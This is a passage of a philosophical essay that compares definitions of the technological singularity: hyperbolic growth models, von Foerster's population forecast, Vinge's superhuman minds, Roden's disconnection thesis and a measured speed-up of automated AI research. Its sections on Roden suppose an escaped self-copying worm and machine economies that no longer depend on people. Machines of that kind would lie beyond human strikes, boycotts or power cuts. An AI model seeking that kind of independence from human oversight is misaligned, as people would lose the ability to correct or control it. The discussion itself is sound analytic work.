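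The result is much more sensitive to the exponent. Kendiukhov also considers the general case d*A*/d*t* = *kAⁿ*, where *A* becomes infinite at a finite date whenever *n* is greater than 1. With his growth rate, the wait between human level and infinity is 2.2 years if *n* is 2, about 22 years if *n* is 1.1, and about 216 years if *n* is 1.01. If *n* is 1, growth is exponential and *A* never becomes infinite. Every case with *n* greater than 1 contains a mathematical singularity, but a person might live through one of them and notice only steady progress. We can't infer *n* from processor performance in the human phase, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, so estimating it for AI research requires evidence about that research.

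He also proposes two definitions. In a *weak singularity*, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In a *strong singularity*, it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because people can compare machine and human intelligence in many ways, and a machine whose intelligence approached infinity would surpass humans in all of them. This is an extreme form of the hyperbola's advantage. But Kendiukhov also accepts that physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, so under his strong definition, as with infinite progress, the sceptic is right that no singularity will happen. The model could still usefully describe growth before the limits take effect.

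### Kurzweil's singularity without an infinity

Kurzweil avoids this problem by predicting growth rates that are extremely large but finite. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He expects it in 2045. He compares it to the singularities of mathematics and physics, but he thinks it will look like a break in history only from the limited viewpoint of people today.

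Exponential growth has no special moment. Yakovenko describes this as a symmetry, because an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. In the example above, *y* multiplies by 2.72 between year 0 and year 10, and by the same factor between year 100 and year 110. The "knee" that Kurzweil describes, where the curve seems to turn from nearly flat to nearly vertical, depends on how the graph is drawn. Changing the vertical scale moves the knee to a different year, and on a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line with no knee. Exponential growth cannot be enough for a singularity, because a savings account with a fixed interest rate grows exponentially too.

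Kurzweil would object that he claims more than this, because the chip industry's success attracts larger budgets and so raises the growth rate, which he calls double exponential growth. Kendiukhov shows that such growth follows when the growth rate depends on the logarithm of *A*, and that *A* then stays finite at every date. Double exponential growth is faster than ordinary exponential growth, and a savings account doesn't grow this way, but it still doesn't single out a year.

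Kurzweil sets the date at 2045 because he expects machines to reach a threshold then, offering about a billion times the computing power of all the human brains of 2005. If computing power doubled every year, a threshold of a million times would bring the singularity forward by ten years, and a threshold of a thousand times by twenty. Kurzweil can choose a threshold, and with one his definition is neither trivial nor hard to check. But the curve then only predicts when the threshold that defines the event will be reached. The choice of threshold needs a separate argument that human life would be transformed at a billion times and not at a thousand.

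### Growth modes and economic explosions

Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Chalmers's conclusion as too weak, uses "singularity" for an overwhelming departure from an earlier growth trend. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after farming began, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Each of these periods is a *growth mode*, with roughly exponential growth at its own rate. By Hanson's definition, the shifts to farming and industry were both singularities, and machine intelligence might cause the next.

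The change to farming sped up growth about 280-fold and the change to industry 60-fold. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests the economy would double at least once a quarter, and possibly once a week.

His definition excludes ordinary progress, can be checked against economic statistics, and doesn't require anything to become infinite. It also gives a concrete picture of the world afterwards, since an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. The forecast is much weaker than the definition. It extrapolates from two changes, and the oldest growth rate is inferred from rough population estimates. Two past jumps in growth rates can't show that another will happen, or how large it would be.

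The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment, as in double exponential growth. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. In their models, automating all tasks in goods production can lead to Type I, and automating all tasks in research can lead to Type II. If an essential task is not automated, it can hold back the whole economy and prevent both.

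The distinction is useful because "accelerating growth" can refer to two different mathematical claims. It is less useful for recognising an explosion while it is happening, because Type I and Type II explosions could produce similar figures for years. People living through either would care much more about how fast the growth rate was rising than about what it would do in the limit.

William Nordhaus, another economist, tested in 2015 whether an economic singularity was approaching. Kendiukhov reports that Nordhaus treated the singularity as a marked acceleration of growth, without separating growth that becomes infinite from growth that doesn't, and that most of the tests suggested it was not near. Omitting that distinction does little harm here, because an economy that shows no acceleration isn't approaching either kind of growth. But the tests used economic data from before 2015, so they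 can't rule out an acceleration caused by later AI, and they would not have detected a rise in machine intelligence that had yet to affect output.

According to Kendiukhov, models of explosive growth were unpopular with economists because there was little evidence for them and because they required production without diminishing returns, so that each additional unit of labour or capital would add at least as much as the one before. The best evidence for hyperbolic growth comes from population.

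### The forecast for November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began with the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well. As such a population grows, its members compete for food and the growth rate falls. People, they argued, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and might grow faster. They tested this on 24 estimates of world population from roughly the past two thousand years and arrived at

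*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. It differed from the estimates by about 7% on average, and it became infinite at 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way. Yakovenko explains that the choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

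That day is now weeks away, and the forecast has failed. The formula gives about 500 billion people for July 2026. The United Nations estimate that month was 8.3 billion, as reported in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

The date when the trend broke is harder to establish, because it depends on whether we look at population or its growth rate. For decades, population was above the curve. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993. Yakovenko, who fitted a slightly different hyperbola to the years after 1700, finds that population departs from it after 2000.

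The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in 1970 according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. To stay on von Foerster's curve, the rate had to rise from 1.7% a year in 1970 to 3.7% in 2000, but it fell instead. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025), a later analysis based on growth rates, finds that the hyperbolic pattern held for about 290 years and has been reversed for the last six decades. Population therefore kept up with the forecast for more than twenty years after the acceleration behind it had ended. This makes changes in the growth rate a better guide to a coming singularity than the level of a quantity, which can match a curve long after the acceleration that produced it has stopped.

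The trend broke because people had fewer children. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) attributes this to urbanisation, better access to education and other social changes. Kurier reports that the average number of children per woman has fallen from four to about 2.2. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted society to bring the average family down to almost exactly this size, "just a little above two children", through some deliberate mechanism such as heavy taxes on larger families. Most of the fall happened without any such worldwide mechanism.

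Two equations in Yakovenko's paper help explain why this was enough to end hyperbolic growth. One variable is population, and the other combines knowledge, technology and living standards. Each makes the other grow faster, because more people produce more knowledge and more knowledge supports more people. Together they produce a curve that heads for infinity. If population stops responding and stays constant, the number of people producing knowledge no longer grows, and the same equations give only exponential growth. The singularity disappears even though both quantities are still far from any physical limit.

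Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues conclude that general constraints should also prevent a singularity in AI. The population figures are weak support for this. Population growth slowed because parents chose smaller families, and companies that run AI systems have no similar reason to make fewer copies as they become richer. AI may well run into other constraints, such as a shortage of electricity or useful ideas, but the history of birth rates isn't evidence about those.

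Even before the break, the figures did not fix the date of the singularity very precisely. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to population and economic output that reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. According to Yakovenko, they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population and obtained reasonable fits with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. His own fit gives 2030, but he replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people that year, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Forecasters who agree closely about population over the past three centuries can still disagree completely about the next fifty years. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and its estimate for July 2026 is already above Yakovenko's maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

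### The logistic objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks that the idea of the singularity mistakes logistic growth for exponential growth. He argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for ever and that real growth processes are logistic. Kurzweil may therefore be mistaking the steep middle of an S-curve for the beginning of an explosion. Modis found that both an exponential and a logistic curve fitted a list of milestones in the history of the universe, from the evolution of life to modern technology.

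Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. The successive S-curves then add up to something close to an exponential. American oil production shows that a new technology can restart growth. Production peaked around 1970 and declined for decades, and seemed to have reached its limit, until hydraulic fracturing took it above the old peak. But nothing guarantees that a successor will arrive in time, or at all, and Kurzweil's evidence consists largely of cases where one did.

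Modis is probably right that there is some ceiling, which would rule out infinite growth but not a transformation. His objection is uninformative without an estimate of the ceiling's height, and early data give only poor estimates. Modis has acknowledged weaknesses in the accuracy of S-curve forecasts, and fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low. He also estimates that a logistic process at Kurzweil's knee would grow by a further factor of only about 100. That might be disappointing for the number of transistors on a chip, but a hundredfold rise in the output of scientific research within a few decades would be among the largest changes in history.

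Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term historical trends, makes a related objection. He finds that the milestones in Kurzweil's book fit a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029, although Kurzweil describes his trends as exponential. A similar list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027, close to von Foerster's date. Korotayev takes these dates as inflection points, after which the pace of change will start to slow, as population growth already has. He may be right, but lists of milestones are poor evidence for either a singularity or a slowdown. Someone has to choose the events, and people know recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so milestones would cluster near the present even if the pace of change were constant.

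### How much acceleration is enough

The population forecast also shows what is wrong with defining the singularity as a literal infinity. Von Foerster never believed that there would be infinitely many people in 2026, and Canal 26 describes the date as the limit of the model. Under that definition, nothing observable on 13 November would count as the singularity, since no census could count infinitely many people. Critics who want to abandon the word are right that such infinities are artefacts of the mathematics.

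We also can't infer from the infinity what life would be like shortly before it. In the numerical example, *y* reaches 10 one year before the singularity, 100 about five weeks before, and 1,000 about four days before. If *y* is economic output, the equation is consistent with society changing beyond recognition at any of these levels, or at none of them if most of the output goes to building more machines.

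Defenders can reply that a finite stretch of hyperbolic growth is enough, because the model describes a momentous event before it breaks down. Johansen and Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, say that singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". In the speed explosion, ten doublings take just under four years and make computers 1,024 times as fast. All the later doublings, including the physically impossible ones, would fit into the last day and a half.

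Population again provides the best evidence. It grew hyperbolically from about 1700 to the late twentieth century, rising roughly tenfold. What Yakovenko calls the characteristic time of growth had once been 2,800 years, so people hardly noticed change during their lives. By the end of the hyperbolic period, it had fallen to a human lifetime or less. Human affairs had changed radically by then, even though the curve never came near infinity.

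This reply is convincing, but it makes the definition harder to write. Without the infinity, the definition has to specify how long doubling times must keep shrinking and how far the quantity must rise. The exact threshold is unimportant only if growth stays hyperbolic until it has passed every plausible threshold. If any period of shrinking doubling times were enough, population growth after 1700 would count, and the singularity would already be over, as it is on a loose reading of Ulam's sentence.

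A stricter version might require world economic output to double ten times within a decade, with each doubling faster than the last. Nothing in history comes close, and at the present rate ten doublings would take 150 years. Statisticians could check whether this had happened, and sceptics could deny that it ever will. But the definition would apply equally to a boom directed by people and to one in which machines made all the decisions and people could no longer follow what was happening.

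## Defining it by what humans can no longer predict or take part in

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*), Vinge (1993) treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He would therefore not have counted a human-directed boom as a singularity, however fast its growth. He also suspected that von Neumann, in the conversation Ulam recalled, was thinking of ordinary progress.

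For Vinge, the singularity is the point at which minds greater than ours begin to drive events, so people can no longer predict what will happen. The philosopher David Roden later replaced unpredictability with another kind of exclusion, in which some of our technological descendants stop needing people.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised, he added, if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it:

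- Someone builds computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge took the number of routes as an extra reason for confidence, but it is a weaker reason than it looks because, by his own account, all but the biological route depend largely on better hardware and so could fail together. In the failure he described, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s because nobody could automate hardware design. People would own very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". By describing this alternative, Vinge left open whether the event would happen, as the fourth test requires.

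Vinge is less clear about what counts as greater than human. He said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that were enough, the singularity would have happened by 1993.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-level mind that runs very fast. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner does almost two years' worth of thinking while they do a minute's worth. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind that differs in kind from a human one. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not arrive at any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

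Vinge's main analogy is the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. A species may need thousands of generations to evolve thicker fur, whereas a person who imagines a cold winter can make a coat. Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run such "what if" experiments in their heads. Superhuman minds would run them much faster still, and their era would differ from the human past as radically as people differ from the lower animals.

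The analogy makes a very large change plausible, but it relies on a single precedent and on a gain in speed, which on its own produces only weak superhumanity. Vinge needs a further reason to think that faster simulation would lead to minds of a different kind.

Vinge thought his fellow science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. Those who tried to extrapolate carefully from technology ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most extravagant fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to posthuman beings. In his 1983 piece for *Omni*, he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

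A novelist can describe a spaceship faster than any real one by giving its speed, but to describe a plan that no human could think of, the novelist would have to think of it. The novelist can say that a character is brilliant and that the plan worked, but any plan the novelist describes will be no cleverer than the novelist. This limits forecasting less than it limits fiction, because a forecaster may need to know only that the plan will work.

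Vinge concluded that the singularity is "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Economists, for example, build their models on the assumption that people do the inventing and the buying, so a century of data on human behaviour would be a poor guide to an economy in which other minds did both. But people may find new models when old ones fail. Physicists discarded Newton's mechanics when studying objects that move at close to the speed of light, and they can predict their behaviour very well with Einstein's theory.

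### A blank left on purpose

Vinge writes that he has "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity. This gap follows from the idea itself. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, calls Vinge's position "reflexively anti-prognostic" and compares the future after a singularity to Kant's thing-in-itself, meaning reality apart from the way human minds represent it. On this view, any future we could foresee would not be a future after the singularity, so at best we can foresee the conditions that lead up to it.

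A definition can identify something that nobody can yet describe. "The first child born in the year 2100" refers to one person, though nobody today can say what that person will be like. Vinge likewise identifies the singularity by its cause, the creation of minds greater than ours. He also lists symptoms that would come before it, such as machines taking over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas becoming commonplace within months instead of decades. Readers therefore know what to watch for, which they would not if he had defined the singularity only as an event about which nothing can be said.

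Vinge still describes some of what might follow the singularity. He expects strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to suit a problem. He thinks humans might become extinct, and machines of human ability might do minor jobs inside larger minds. Although he finds the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", he says much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

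These are predictions, even if tentative ones. On the most charitable reading, Vinge expects present models to become unreliable but doesn't claim that nobody can say anything true about the later world. People may be unable to predict a future that they could still understand and describe.

### The stock market and the weather

The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued on his blog that this kind of definition is trivial. If a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is a singularity that never stops, and so are most aspects of the weather. Many past social changes would also count, since hardly anyone in the 1440s foresaw mass literacy and hardly anyone in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution. Szabo saw nothing new in a future that futurists can't predict, because they have always predicted badly.

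He is right about a definition that mentions only prediction, because forecasts on every subject become useless beyond some point. For the weather, that point is about two weeks away.

A commenter under his post replied that these failures are only partial. Nobody knows next month's share prices, but shares tend to rise over long periods. Climate scientists disagree about whether the planet will warm by one degree or five, but none of them expects a million. But we can't even say whether there will be people after a singularity. The same would be true if a large asteroid were on an uncertain course, though, and that wouldn't be a singularity.

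The commenter added that the best guess about the world after a singularity gives every possibility equal probability. The probability of an outcome then depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is "people survive" and "people die out", the probability of extinction is one half. If the list splits survival into "people survive in charge" and "people survive as dependants", the probability of extinction falls to one third. Anyone who prefers one of these lists is already claiming to know something about the world after a singularity.

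A better reply is that the two kinds of ignorance have different causes. Weather forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow, and better instruments and faster computers let us forecast further ahead. We can't foresee what a greater mind will do because it can think of things that we can't, and better instruments would not change that. Defining the singularity by this cause also excludes the asteroid, which has no mind.

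The stock market is harder to exclude. Share prices are difficult to predict largely because thousands of other investors have already acted on whatever was predictable. Anyone trying to beat the market is therefore competing with a system that combines more knowledge than any one person has. Chess programs are also hard to exclude, since even a world champion can't reliably predict their moves. To exclude both, the definition has to require minds that surpass people and their institutions at most kinds of mental work and have enough influence to shape events in general.

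This amended definition excludes ordinary progress, but it no longer needs the part about prediction. If Vinge is right that such minds would make the future unpredictable, the definition covers the same events with or without that part. If he is wrong, as Bostrom has argued, that part excludes events the definition should cover. Suppose forecasters correctly predict that within twenty years machines will run the economy, cure most diseases and pay everyone a pension. Greater minds would have transformed human affairs beyond recognition, but under this definition there would have been no singularity, because forecasters had predicted the change.

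It is also unclear whose predictions matter. Two of Vinge's routes improve humans, and people who had taken one of them might foresee events that baffled everyone else. The same event would then be a singularity for some people and not for others. Specifying the cause of the ignorance answers Szabo's objection, but the resulting definition is based on cognitive capacity, much like Good's. The prediction horizon is better treated as a possible consequence of a singularity than as its definition.

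### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden begins with a moral problem in Vinge's essay. If posthumans would be too different for us to understand, we can't judge whether creating them would be good or bad. But our own technology may create them, so it would be irresponsible to ignore the question. Roden calls this the posthuman impasse. To get around it, he needs a definition of posthumans that doesn't depend on understanding them.

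Thorstad took his three-part definition from the collection of essays that includes Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012). Roden starts with the deliberately weak claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or even greater intelligence.

Roden writes "alteration" instead of "enhancement" because posthumans might lose some human abilities while gaining others that we have no concept of. He imagines people whose brains share a rich form of thought without words. They might eventually stop using language and lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express. We would find it hard to call them simply better or worse than us, but they could still be posthuman.

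Roden then widens the idea of *descent*, because posthumans might be artificial intelligences, synthetic organisms or uploaded minds as well as our biological descendants. He calls something a *wide human descendant* if it results from a technically mediated process caused by part of the human system or by an earlier wide human descendant. If engineers build a robot, and that robot builds another without their help, both are wide human descendants, and so is every later robot in the line.

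Roden calls the human system in this definition the *Wide Human*. It consists of biological humans and the languages, institutions, tools and domestic animals that they depend on and that depend on them. For example, cities and financial markets can't operate without people, and people can calculate with very large numbers only because they have learned written numerals and methods such as long division.

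Technology has even shaped human bodies. Dairy farming, which began around 10,000 BC, favoured genes that allow adults to digest milk. Roden therefore sees no point in looking for a purely biological humanity from which posthumans could depart. By his definition, something belongs to the Wide Human if it depends on that system to keep functioning and contributes to its operation to some degree, as a toothbrush and a mobile phone both do.

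*Disconnection* is the final step. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of something that has. Roden calls such things "feral" because they have become able to function and reproduce outside the human network. He kept both conditions in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014), as quoted in Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*.

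Similarly, on one common account in biology, two populations of animals are different species when they no longer interbreed, whatever they look like. This account separates species by a relation between populations, so nobody has to identify an essence that every member of one has and every member of the other lacks. Roden treats the difference between humans and posthumans in the same way.

### From a horizon to a relation

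Roden had earlier stayed closer to Vinge. *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2011), an abstract for the later chapter, begins by using the name "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that posthuman lives would be cognitively inaccessible to us or have values we can't compare with our own. Further on, it describes disconnection as descendants of the Wide Human "splitting off". The finished chapter defines disconnection only by the splitting off and treats incomprehensible thoughts as one possible cause among several.

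This lets us establish that a disconnection has happened without knowing what the posthumans are like. Suppose a colony of machines on a distant asteroid stops importing fuel, spare parts and instructions from Earth, but keeps working and building new machines for a century. We would have good evidence that it no longer depended on us, even if we couldn't decipher any of its messages.

A system can be disconnected even if people understand it. If the colony consisted of simple robots running a short program that people wrote, engineers might understand it completely, but it would still be disconnected. A bank, by contrast, might rely on a trading system whose reasoning nobody could follow. That system would still belong to the Wide Human as long as people maintained it and used its results.

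Roden agrees with Vinge that we can't know in advance what posthumans would be like, but for a different reason. He expects disconnection to be an emergent result of a long process, and nobody can work out that result from the starting conditions. For example, modern programming languages are built on formal languages developed in the nineteenth century by mathematicians and philosophers such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Nobody then could have predicted from such abstract work how computing would affect the world.

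Szabo could rightly answer that this is just the ordinary unpredictability of history, but that doesn't undermine Roden's definition, which doesn't mention prediction. Roden also expects the ignorance to be temporary. Once posthumans existed, people might study them, perhaps with the help of intermediaries who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

### An escaped computer worm

Suppose engineers write a program that copies itself across a company's network and repairs faults. A copying error then removes the command that stops it. The program becomes a computer worm and spreads to computers all over the world. It no longer repairs faults or responds to instructions, so nobody controls it.

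Read literally, the definition is far too broad, because it counts the worm as posthuman. On Roden's account, the worm belongs to the Wide Human only if it both depends on the system and contributes to it. It still depends on the system but no longer contributes anything, so a technical alteration has ended its membership and made it posthuman. All its later copies are posthuman too, since they are its wide descendants.

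Roden's description of posthumans as feral gives a more sensible result. The worm copies itself without permission, but it can't function outside the human network, because people build, repair and power every computer on which it runs. Roden makes the same point about the artificial intelligence of the time, which he thought was far from disconnection because it needed people to build and maintain it and human artefacts to power it. The literal definition and the feral description give different results for anything that takes from the human system without giving back, and disconnection is a momentous event only under the feral description.

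Roden later dealt with a similar problem explicitly in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), by stipulating that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise every ruin, wrecked ship and discarded phone would become posthuman when it lost its human use. An agent, in the minimal sense of his 2014 book, is a self-maintaining system with some *functional autonomy*, the capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Learning a skill increases a person's functional autonomy, and arthritis reduces it.

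This excludes the discarded phone, which does nothing to keep itself going. The worm is less clear. It exploits other people's computers to survive, and would do so better if it could hide from antivirus software. Functional autonomy is a matter of degree, so the worm has a little, and a definition that required only agency might include it. Its continued dependence on people excludes it. Roden's definition passes this test if a posthuman must be able to maintain itself without the Wide Human, not merely be useless to it.

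### A self-sustaining machine economy

Suppose that machines mine ore, generate power, make computer chips and build their own replacements, with no human workers or customers at any stage. They are products of human technology and can carry on without people, so they are posthuman by Roden's definition. That is surely right, but the definition adds little to the description of the machines.

The definition covers harmless and dreadful futures equally. The machines might stay in the asteroid belt and leave everyone alone, or they might take the Earth apart for raw materials, and they might or might not be conscious. Roden takes his example of the worst case from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to keep up and planets become raw material for more "productive" uses. Roden points out that Stross can decide that this future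 is dreadful because he is its author.

It isn't obvious that a whole economy can be an agent. 根村 (2023), in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of Roden's ethics, explains that for Roden, an assemblage (a whole with powers of its own, made of parts that could exist separately) has agency if it is functionally autonomous, whether or not it represents itself. To be an agent, the machine economy therefore doesn't need a central mind or any idea of what it is, as long as it keeps itself going.

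Functional autonomy also gives the definition some content. People can influence a system that needs them by going on strike, refusing to buy from it or cutting off its power. None of these would work on an economy that needed nothing from people. Roden's definition therefore implies that after a disconnection, people have lost this kind of leverage over part of what they created. They may still have other kinds, such as weapons or persuasion.

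The definition gives a stranger answer if the machines trade with people. Suppose they produce 99% of the world's goods, but buy a few components from human workshops and sell electricity to human towns. These machines would have transformed human affairs, yet they would still belong to the Wide Human because they depend on it and contribute to it. Half a dozen self-copying robots on an asteroid would fall outside it without having transformed human affairs.

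Utopia or Dystopia similarly objects that truly disruptive change is more likely to come from inside the Wide Human, which has far more resources than any separate group. Roden can reduce the difficulty by requiring only the *capacity* for independence. Machines that buy human-made components only for convenience, and could easily make their own, would then be effectively disconnected already. But this capacity is harder to observe than actual separation, because the surest way to test it would be to stop supplying the components.

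Even with this amendment, disconnection is not the same as a singularity, and Roden doesn't claim that it is. The robots on the asteroid would be posthuman while life on Earth went on as before. Superhuman machines that governed every country but needed human technicians would change human affairs completely without becoming posthuman. A definition of the singularity based on his idea would also have to require that the disconnected agents be powerful enough to matter to everyone else.

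Roden accepts that his thesis gives no information about what posthumans would be like. He thinks it shouldn't, because none exist yet and they could arise in very different ways. He is right that a definition shouldn't invent details. According to a review of *Posthuman Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he also argues that neither philosophy nor observation sets a limit to how strange posthuman experience might be.

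But the lack of detail leads him to argue that, since we can judge posthumans only once they exist, we have an interest in creating them or becoming posthuman ourselves. By his own definition, though, they would no longer depend on us at that point, so if we judged that creating them had been a mistake, it might be too late to do anything.

In 2018 Roden went further and conceded that the thesis has no criteria for when a disconnection has occurred. He based this on an imaginary agent, which he calls *hyperplastic*, that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body without losing the ability to make more. Such an agent would have no fixed structure to preserve, so it would not maintain itself in any biological sense we know. It would also have no use for ideas such as belief and desire, because it could never work out how its next alteration would affect them. We might not recognise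 it as an agent, and so might not notice that it had disconnected.

This is a serious problem for Roden, who wants to cover every possible posthuman, but it matters less to someone who wants to recognise a singularity. Roden admits that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in a world like ours. A definition that worked for machine economies but missed some hyperplastic agents would still be useful. Observers could check whether the machines' mines, power stations and factories ran without human help, and for how long.

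If people could no longer predict or take part in events, they could not infer from this how fast anything was changing. Roden allows that a disconnection might happen gradually and take much longer than a human lifetime. A machine economy might need three centuries to become independent, without people noticing any acceleration in any year.

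## Defining it by a measured speed-up of AI research

A disconnection that took three centuries would be too slow to count as an explosion. Researchers who study the automation of AI research care more about speed. They define the event as a large increase in the pace of AI progress, caused by AI systems doing AI research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

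The definition specifies a quantity (the pace of AI progress), a cause (AI itself) and a threshold (years of progress in months). Good named a cause but no threshold, while Hanson's jumps in economic growth are measurable but could have any cause. Researchers can measure some kinds of AI progress without a scale of intelligence that covers both mice and machines. For example, if new software does the same task as the old software with half the computing power, the new software is twice as efficient.

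The speed-up would begin inside a few companies, so outsiders with the right information could notice it before the rest of the world changed. Chan and colleagues want companies to report what share of research contributions AI produces and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient.

The threshold is the vaguest part. "Years into months" could mean two years of progress in twelve months, which requires only a doubling of the pace, or five years of progress in one month, which requires a sixtyfold increase.

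### When progress speeds itself up

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because companies can use improved software in their research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. In what they call a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI systems join the research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

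A growing workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on a number that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, *r*. (The letter stood for other quantities in earlier examples.) In a simple version, *r* is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so the amount of work done per year rises in proportion to their capability.

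If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of capability takes 1.78 times as much work as the previous one, since 2^(1/1.2) is 1.78. But the workforce has also doubled, so the doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and therefore 1.35 times as long. If *r* is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

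The table shows the results when the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
| 1.0 | equally long | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 19 days | 3.4 years |

Capability rises 1,024-fold in every row. If *r* stays above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling times add up to a finite length of time.

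Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and the models stylised. The difference between 1.2 and 1.9 also matters. In the simple version, the pace becomes ten times as fast once software is about 130 times as capable as at the start if *r* is 1.9, but only once it is a million times as capable if *r* is 1.2. If the best possible software were only a thousand times as capable as today's, the pace at *r* = 1.2 would peak at about three times its starting value. So even with *r* above 1, software may reach its limit before the pace increases dramatically.

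It isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose that *r* is only 0.7, that software has been doubling once a year, and that automation suddenly makes the research workforce ten times as large. The next doubling takes about five weeks. Each one after that takes longer than the last, but the first five still fit into one year. That is five years of progress at the old rate, which arguably meets Chan and colleagues' definition even though progress is slowing down from the start.

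The definition could require only a large speed-up, however it arises and however long it lasts, or it could require a speed-up that keeps causing further speed-up. The first version is easier to observe, but the second is closer to what Good had in mind, since in his intelligence explosion each machine designs a better one.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI research needs computers to test ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them. If the number of computers stays fixed, a much larger workforce may have to wait to use them.

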